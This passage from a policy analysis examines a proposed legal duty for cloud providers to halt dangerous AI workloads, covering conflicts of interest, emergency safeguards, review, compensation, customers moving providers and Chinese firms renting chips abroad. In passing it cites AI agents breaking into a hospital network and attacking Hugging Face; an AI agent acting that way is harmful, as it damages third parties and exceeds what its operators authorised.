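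This is an objection to foreign control over shutdowns, and many who raise it don't oppose halting dangerous AI. Civo's chief executive, Mark Boost, who wants Britain to depend less on foreign technology, told ITPro that emergency shutdown powers for British ministers were "a necessary safeguard". A European duty on European providers would largely satisfy people who share his view, but an American duty would strengthen their case for relying less on foreign technology, particularly after the US order in June that led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide.

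India's government drew a similar lesson from Nayara. An official told The Indian Express that the government was considering whether to make companies in critical sectors use Indian cloud systems, but admitted that India did not yet have any good enough to compete with the American ones.

Attempts to reassure customers could also make dangerous workloads harder to halt. Microsoft has expanded its sovereign services to give customers more control over encryption keys and to support systems disconnected from its cloud (Singal, 2026, *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*). A provider cannot remotely stop a machine disconnected from its network, so a capability duty would have to exempt such systems, ban them for some AI work, or require the customer to keep someone on site who can switch them off.

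### When the provider has a stake in the customer

A cloud provider may own part of one AI developer and compete with another, while renting machines to both. If the law required the provider to judge for itself which workloads were dangerous, it could halt its competitor's on weak evidence and give its business partner the benefit of the doubt. The competitor would have reason to suspect such bias even if the provider was honest.

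The provider's threshold for halting, *W* / (*W* + *L*), shows how large the bias could be. *W* is the provider's cost from a wrongful halt, and *L* is its cost from a missed one. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a missed halt would cost the provider $50 million regardless of the customer.

Suppose that failing to halt a dangerous workload would cost the provider $50 million, and that wrongly halting a customer it has no ties to would cost the same. The provider should then halt that customer when the probability of danger exceeds 50%. Wrongly halting a developer that it partly owns would also reduce the value of its shares, and if that raises the cost to $200 million, the threshold rises to 80%. A competitor's contract might also be worth $50 million, but if the competitor's users bring $40 million of business to the provider's own model during the interruption, the net cost is only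 $10 million and the threshold falls to about 17%. At an estimated 40% probability of danger, the provider would halt only its competitor.

A company can be on both sides at once. Google has invested in Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so an outsider could not easily predict how Google's interests would affect its decisions.

An order duty removes most of this problem because officials choose whom to halt, although they may rely on evidence from a provider with its own interests. A notice duty removes less of it because the provider decides which complaints to believe. Legislators could require the people who make that decision to work separately from the provider's AI business and investment team. They could also require the provider to disclose its financial ties to any customer it halts, so that a reviewer knows when to look more closely.

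### Safeguards when an attack lasts minutes

Suppose a hospital reports that the security company's agent has broken into its network, and the provider's traffic records show that the attack is continuing. The hospital may lose more patient records every minute. Safeguards that make the provider wait would protect the customer but prolong the harm to the hospital, so a workable law has to specify which safeguards must come before the halt and which can follow it.

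Graduated measures are fast enough if the provider has prepared them, but the mildest one is not always suitable. Slowing the agent down would still let it steal records. Disconnecting its machine from the internet would end the attack almost at once and leave the machine's files in place. The provider could reconnect the machine within minutes if the security company showed that the hospital had agreed to a test.

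The provider cannot give notice first in this case, because even an hour's warning would let a real criminal finish. It can still call the customer as it cuts the connection and explain which machines it has stopped and why. The security company may not know what its agent is doing, so the call could lead it to stop other copies that the provider has missed. After Nayara, Microsoft promised to tell Indian customers about foreign government orders to suspend their services, and to seek legal remedies, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Updates Compliance After Nayara Fiasco*. Those promises suit sanctions cases, where a few days' delay rarely matters.

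A named human decision-maker might have prevented the Nayara cut-off, since a person could have asked why EU law applied to an Indian account. But the review by senior leaders that Microsoft has introduced would be too slow for an emergency at two in the morning. A duty engineer with authority to block a connection could act in time, and a more senior person could decide within a few hours whether to keep the block in place. Software might reasonably impose the first short block, as long as it expired unless a person confirmed it.

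Stopping a machine usually leaves its stored files intact, so a customer with frequent checkpoints loses little work in a wrongful halt. If a provider wrongly halts a training run on 10,000 chips that saves a checkpoint every hour, the developer loses an average of half an hour's work, or 5,000 chip-hours, which is $15,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. If the chips then stand idle for a week, the loss is about $5 million. Even with checkpoints preserved, the loss therefore depends mainly on how long the halt lasts.

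The law should also state which files customers can get back after a provider halts their workloads. Nayara needed its email and business records, which posed no danger, but Microsoft was afraid to return them. A statute could require providers to return ordinary records promptly but hold a suspect model's parameters until somebody has reviewed the case. If providers returned the parameters too, a customer training a dangerous model could resume training elsewhere.

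**Independent review** can't come before a halt that has to happen in minutes, but it can limit how long a mistaken halt lasts. The Delhi court called Microsoft back within two days, which is fast for a court, but Nayara remained without a court order protecting it. In the SAP case, the wait was more than a year. A standing panel with technical staff could review the logs and the testing agreement within 24 hours, and the halt could end automatically unless the panel confirmed it. The panel would be less useful for a training run, where the dispute would be over a forecast and the evidence could take weeks to assess.

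Compensation comes too late to keep a business running, and it affects how the provider behaves. If the provider has to pay for every wrongful halt, it will hesitate even when a hospital is under attack. If the law instead gives it immunity for halts made in good faith, an innocent customer bears the whole loss. A public or industry fund could compensate the customer without making the provider hesitate. The fund could be expensive, especially if the customer's own users also need to claim. ITPro reports that 45% of the large businesses in Proton's survey expected a day of downtime to cost more than €50,000.

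Public reports of halts could, over several years, provide the evidence that this debate lacks, though they don't help anyone during an attack. A provider could publish the number of halts, the reason for each, how long each lasted, how many it reversed, and whether it had a financial interest in the customer. It could delay or combine details that would identify a victim or help an attacker.

### Whether a statute would earn more trust than a contract

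Supporters of a halting duty reply that customers already accept the risk of sudden cut-offs when they sign contracts that give the provider wide discretion. Under a public rule, customers would at least know when a halt could happen and what they could do about it.

The main AI vendors' standard terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the vendor's control, according to research by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London (Solicitors Journal, 2026). The vendor then doesn't have to provide the service, but the customer usually still has to pay for it. A large customer may be able to negotiate proper notice and a promise to resume service quickly. An accountancy practice probably can't, but a statute could give it similar protection.

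A new duty would not necessarily limit providers' existing discretion, however. If Parliament required providers to halt certain workloads but left their contracts alone, customers could be cut off in two ways instead of one. The reply works only if the safeguards apply whenever a provider halts a workload because it seems dangerous, whether under the statute or under its contract. Providers could then still respond to threats that legislators had not foreseen, but they would have to give reasons and accept a review.

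How the law describes danger also matters. A security company can understand a rule against attacking systems without permission, and can protect itself by keeping signed agreements. Under a rule against workloads that pose a "catastrophic risk", a developer would have little idea whether its next training run could be halted. The Nayara case shows that even a public list of names leaves room for error when a law does not make clear whose accounts it covers.

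Some companies have begun to ask AI vendors for contract terms that would let them intervene if a vendor's system went wrong, according to a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. These companies want to decide for themselves when to stop a system, so their requests do not show that they would welcome a halt by the provider. But a cloud customer may also be attacked by someone else's AI agent. A hospital that worries about a mistaken halt might accept a narrow duty that also lets it get an attack on its own network stopped.

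A narrow duty with prompt review would probably serve small customers in the country that passes the law better than their current contracts do. Foreign customers have less reason to feel reassured, because a legislature they did not elect could widen the duty later.

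## Whether customers would move to less careful providers

Customers who distrust a halting duty can move to a provider that doesn't have one. Opponents of a duty therefore predict that careful providers would lose revenue and that dangerous workloads would continue elsewhere. Careful providers could lose revenue even if no dangerous workloads continued elsewhere, though people often treat the two predictions as one.

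A bank that fears a mistaken halt might move its harmless chatbot abroad. The careful provider would lose a large contract, but nobody would be in more danger. If a criminal moved a hacking agent, the provider would lose little income, since an agent can do a lot of damage on a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. Lost revenue does affect safety indirectly. Heim and colleagues point out that a government is less able to oversee AI development when its country's providers lose market share.

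### Who else rents out machines

The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that companies worldwide spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The table combines Synergy's estimates from that article with its figures for some smaller providers from ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

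| Provider | Type of company | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | General cloud provider | 26% |
| Microsoft | General cloud provider | 19% |
| Google | General cloud provider | 16% |
| Oracle | General cloud provider | 4% |
| Alibaba | Chinese general cloud provider | 4% |
| SpaceX, including the former xAI | AI developer that also sells cloud services | About 3% |
| CoreWeave | AI specialist | 2% |
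| Anthropic | AI developer that sells access to its models | 2% |
| Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and China's three big telecoms companies | Chinese providers | About 1% each |

The American companies in the table have more than 70% of the market, so a US law could cover most of it. The Chinese companies have about 10%, and neither American nor British officials could easily make them halt a workload in China.

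AWS's share fell by three percentage points in a year, partly because of "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nine of them were among the 40 largest cloud providers in the second quarter, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). Customers that leave one of the three largest providers therefore have more alternatives than they did a few years ago.

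These figures cover all cloud services, and AI accounts for only about a third of the market. They also leave out machines that companies run for themselves, such as Meta's data centres. A developer with its own data centre doesn't need to move to avoid a duty on cloud providers. Ordinary businesses also ran 36% of their workloads on their own premises in 2025, the same share as in the cloud, according to an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*.

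### Which dangerous workloads can move

Small inference jobs are the easiest to move. Anyone can download an openly released model, and it works equally well on any suitable server. If a provider cut off a criminal's hacking agent, the criminal could open an account elsewhere and have a copy running within hours. The criminal could also buy a server and run the agent in an office, where no cloud provider could halt it.

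The largest training runs are much harder to move, because they need tens of thousands of chips connected by a fast network, and finding 50,000 unused chips in one place could take months. Copying the files would be much faster. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might take up 14 terabytes, including the data needed to resume training, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in about three hours.

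A developer could instead try to split a large run among several providers, so that each part stays below the threshold for a customer check. Heim and colleagues think this would be very difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold were just above what current models use, the developer would need more than ten providers, each with many spare chips. This is a good argument against splitting, but it doesn't apply if one large provider outside the law is willing to take the whole run.

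Many harmful projects fall between these extremes. Someone who adapts an open model to help with cyberattacks might need a few hundred chips, which plenty of neoclouds could supply.

Whether a customer would move also depends on its intentions. The security company doesn't want its agent to break into hospitals, so it has no reason to look for a careless provider, though it might happen to choose one for its lower price. Similarly, OpenAI didn't plan its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it had no reason to choose machines with an attack in mind. A duty would therefore drive away fewer customers whose workloads become dangerous by accident than customers who intend harm.

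### How much movement would cancel the benefit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 dangerous workloads and that providers halt 20% of them without any duty. A duty raises this to 60% at the providers it covers. Providers outside it halt only 10%, because the ones that attract dangerous customers are less careful than average. If a fraction *m* of the dangerous workloads moves to them, the share halted is:

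0.6 × (1 − *m*) + 0.1 × *m* = 0.6 − 0.5*m*

| Workloads that move | Halted by covered providers | Halted by other providers | Total halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 200 | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| 800 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Without the duty, providers would have halted 200 workloads, so the duty increases the number halted if fewer than 80% of the workloads move. On these numbers, an opponent would have to show that most dangerous customers would leave, not just that some would. But if the duty led covered providers to halt only 30% of dangerous workloads, the benefit would disappear once half of the dangerous workloads had moved.

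The calculation also treats every dangerous workload as equally harmful, so it probably overstates the duty's benefit. The customers planning the worst attacks have the most reason to move. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 workloads would cause 90% of the harm, and only those 100 move. Providers would now halt 550 workloads, up from 200. But they would prevent only 15% of the harm (10% of the 90% caused by the worst workloads, plus 60% of the remaining 10%), compared with 20% before. Counting halted workloads could therefore make a duty look successful when it had made people less safe.

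Nobody seems to have measured how often customers move dangerous AI workloads to less careful providers. The closest evidence comes from US export controls on AI chips, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to look for computing power elsewhere.

### How Chinese developers rented chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips rented them abroad on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in South East Asia, and that ByteDance and Alibaba are seeking similar long-term leases. Chinese technology companies have been the biggest customers of data centres in the region.

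These leases show that even very large workloads can move if a large provider will accept them. Oracle is an established American company, so the customers didn't have to use an obscure or careless provider. The customers used a gap in the law, and a halting duty that covered only machines inside one country would leave a similar gap.

Outsiders discovered some of the rentals, including journalists in the Shenzhen University case described in Issues in Science and Technology. In July 2026, the US government accused the Chinese AI developer Moonshot of using Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia. CNBC reported on 5 November that Moonshot had also tried to get access through Europe, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*. Tom's Hardware adds that the White House had identified a facility in Thailand, and that the European talks concerned at least 8,000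 chips for inference. One source said that under one proposal, Moonshot would pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

The claims about Moonshot come from the US government and unnamed sources. Many other rentals may be undiscovered. Nvidia's sales figures are only indirect evidence of the scale of the business. The share of its revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the export controls began, according to JPMorgan research described in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A billing address doesn't show where the chips went or who used them.

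#### What changed as the rules tightened

In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that would train models for a Chinese company was a "red flag" for possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In June 2026, it confirmed that the foreign offices of Chinese companies also needed licences for advanced chips. But it didn't require legitimate data centres to stop using the chips they already had, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains.

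The November rule on overseas data centres had quicker effects. Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers tried to sell their spare capacity to American ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that sellers also offered thousands of Nvidia B300 chips they had apparently intended for data centres serving Chinese companies.

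The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This suggests the rule reduced Chinese demand, but the price had started falling in October, before the rule came out. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power.

Chinese companies have looked for substitutes. They have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year, according to Tom's Hardware, although these are mostly useful for simpler work. A rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October. Chinese companies expected a supply of up to 3.5 million domestically designed chips this year, against demand of more than 5 million. Some of the biggest firms are now rushing to buy Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's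 *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*.

So far, tighter rules seem to have made computing power more expensive for Chinese developers and pushed them towards less suitable chips, without stopping their work. It is too early to judge the November rule, because data centres have until February to get licences. The same added cost might stop a criminal with little money but would hinder a government less. Chinese technology companies have enormous budgets and can plan years ahead, so most customers with dangerous workloads would probably go to less trouble to keep a large training run going. The companies' behaviour is weak evidence about small inference jobs, which customers could move much more easily.

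### Rules that cover more providers

A government could apply the duty to every provider that serves customers in its country, including foreign companies. Customers could not then avoid it by switching to a local competitor, but they could still avoid it by buying their own machines or using a foreign provider that has no staff or assets in the country and ignores the government's orders.

Exempting small providers would reduce the cost of a duty, but for some workloads it would also create a loophole. A provider with 500 chips can't host the largest training runs, so a rule about those runs can safely exempt it. But it can easily host a hacking agent, and if small providers didn't have to act on victims' complaints, criminals would know to use them.

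The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each buyer acquire up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to run a great many hacking agents. The US government never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

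International agreement would leave customers with fewer places to go. Heim and colleagues suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Such a body could help governments share information and apply similar rules. But agreement may be harder to reach on AI than on money laundering, because most governments want to stop organised crime, while some may doubt that AI is very dangerous. Those governments might use weak rules to attract data centres, as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. Countries building their own computing capacity may also be reluctant to accept outside rules.

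Heim and colleagues also discuss a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. Governments would have a strong reason to join as long as the United States and its allies kept their lead in making chips. But the club could damage the American chip industry by cutting it off from customers.

The United States is already using some of this pressure to support its export controls. The Commerce Department said it would look for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and might restrict imports from them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China responded to the rule by threatening "necessary measures". An agreement on dangerous workloads would be hard to reach if China regarded it as another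 attempt to hold back its AI industry.

### Pressure through Nvidia

A provider that ignores foreign regulators may still need Nvidia's chips. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia began telling cloud companies around the world that at least 51% of their business must come from outside China, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Its sales staff and regional managers reportedly gave the instruction verbally, and only for future contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

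The demands became much stricter after the November rule. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that companies selling Nvidia's chips told neoclouds they would get no more chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Nvidia also told manufacturers to temporarily stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

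On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks its chips' identity and location. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as Tencent leases from Oracle alone. Nvidia hasn't explained what would happen to a company that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

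Governments can also attach conditions to chip sales. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires Chinese buyers of certain approved chips to check their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. In principle, a government or chip supplier could require every buyer to investigate reports of attacks and disconnect the machines involved.

That condition would be harder to enforce than a limit on Chinese customers. Fleet Intelligence can help show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not who has rented it or whether the provider ignored a hospital's complaint. Someone would have to investigate how the provider handled complaints, and Nvidia would be judging companies it wants to sell chips to.

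Nvidia's influence may also be shrinking. According to JPMorgan research reported by NDTV Profit, Nvidia now accounts for 39% of the deals that top AI developers have made for future computing power, down from more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. Google now sells its own AI chips to other data-centre operators. If only Nvidia imposed conditions, some providers could buy from its competitors.

Pressure from suppliers can also be too broad. The November rule lets a data centre serve Chinese companies below a certain limit, but the chip sellers reportedly refuse to supply it if it serves any. American banks similarly closed the accounts of lawful businesses that were expensive to check. A provider can't easily challenge a verbal instruction from a supplier, and its customers may never learn why they lost access to their machines.

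### Compliance costs and the largest providers

A duty meant to control powerful AI companies could strengthen the largest cloud providers. Heim and colleagues warn that new requirements can keep smaller companies out of the market. Suppose every provider must have someone available day and night to deal with reports of attacks. That takes about five people, which might cost $1 million a year, or 5% of revenue for a provider with sales of $20 million. AWS's sales are running at $184 billion a year, so even spending a hundred times as much would take only about 0.05% of its revenue.

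Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because these would apply only to providers capable of supporting very large AI projects. That is a fair answer for checks on large training runs, but not for attacks that use small inference jobs, because a duty that left out small providers would miss many of the machines involved.

The details of a law can also favour large companies directly. The November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but partly exempts certain American-owned buyers. Those buyers must report every month instead, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain. A Malaysian neocloud might therefore wait for a licence while an American-owned competitor in the same country received its chips.

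Shared services could reduce the cost of the duty for small providers. Heim and colleagues want standards agencies to support open-source tools for checking workloads, and several small providers could pay for a joint team to answer complaints at night. Some neoclouds may fail even without the duty. Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit.

A concentrated cloud market has a safety advantage, because a dangerous customer has fewer other providers to move to. But a security company or biology laboratory that a provider wrongly cuts off also has fewer alternatives. A government that tolerated more concentration to stop customers from switching would therefore make each mistaken halt more damaging.

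### One careful provider or a law for all of them

A provider could promise to halt dangerous workloads without waiting for a law, but it could lose customers to competitors that made no such promise. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider has annual revenue of $10 billion and that customers who account for 4% of it would leave for a competitor with a more relaxed policy. The promise would cost the provider $400 million a year. If a law imposed the same policy on its main competitors, the only customers to leave might be those willing to go abroad or buy their own machines. If they accounted for 0.5% of revenue, the provider would lose $50 million a year.

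This gives careful companies a commercial reason to support regulation. Nvidia, for example, says it is applying the new remote-access rules worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. It isn't clear how much this reflects a wish to bind its competitors, since Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress.

A promise by one provider would also stop fewer dangerous workloads. Suppose AWS alone raised its halting rate from 20% to 60%, and that it hosted 26% of the 1,000 dangerous workloads, in line with its share of the whole cloud market. If no customers moved, providers would halt 304 workloads instead of 200. If all of AWS's dangerous customers moved to competitors that still halted 20%, the total would fall back to 200 and AWS would lose those customers' business.

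A law covering all the ordinary providers could raise the total to 600, because dangerous customers could no longer escape it by switching from AWS to Microsoft. But those determined to leave would have to look beyond the ordinary providers, and might move to ones that halt only 10% of dangerous workloads. The law could therefore achieve much more than one company's promise, but would also be more likely to push the worst customers towards the least careful providers.
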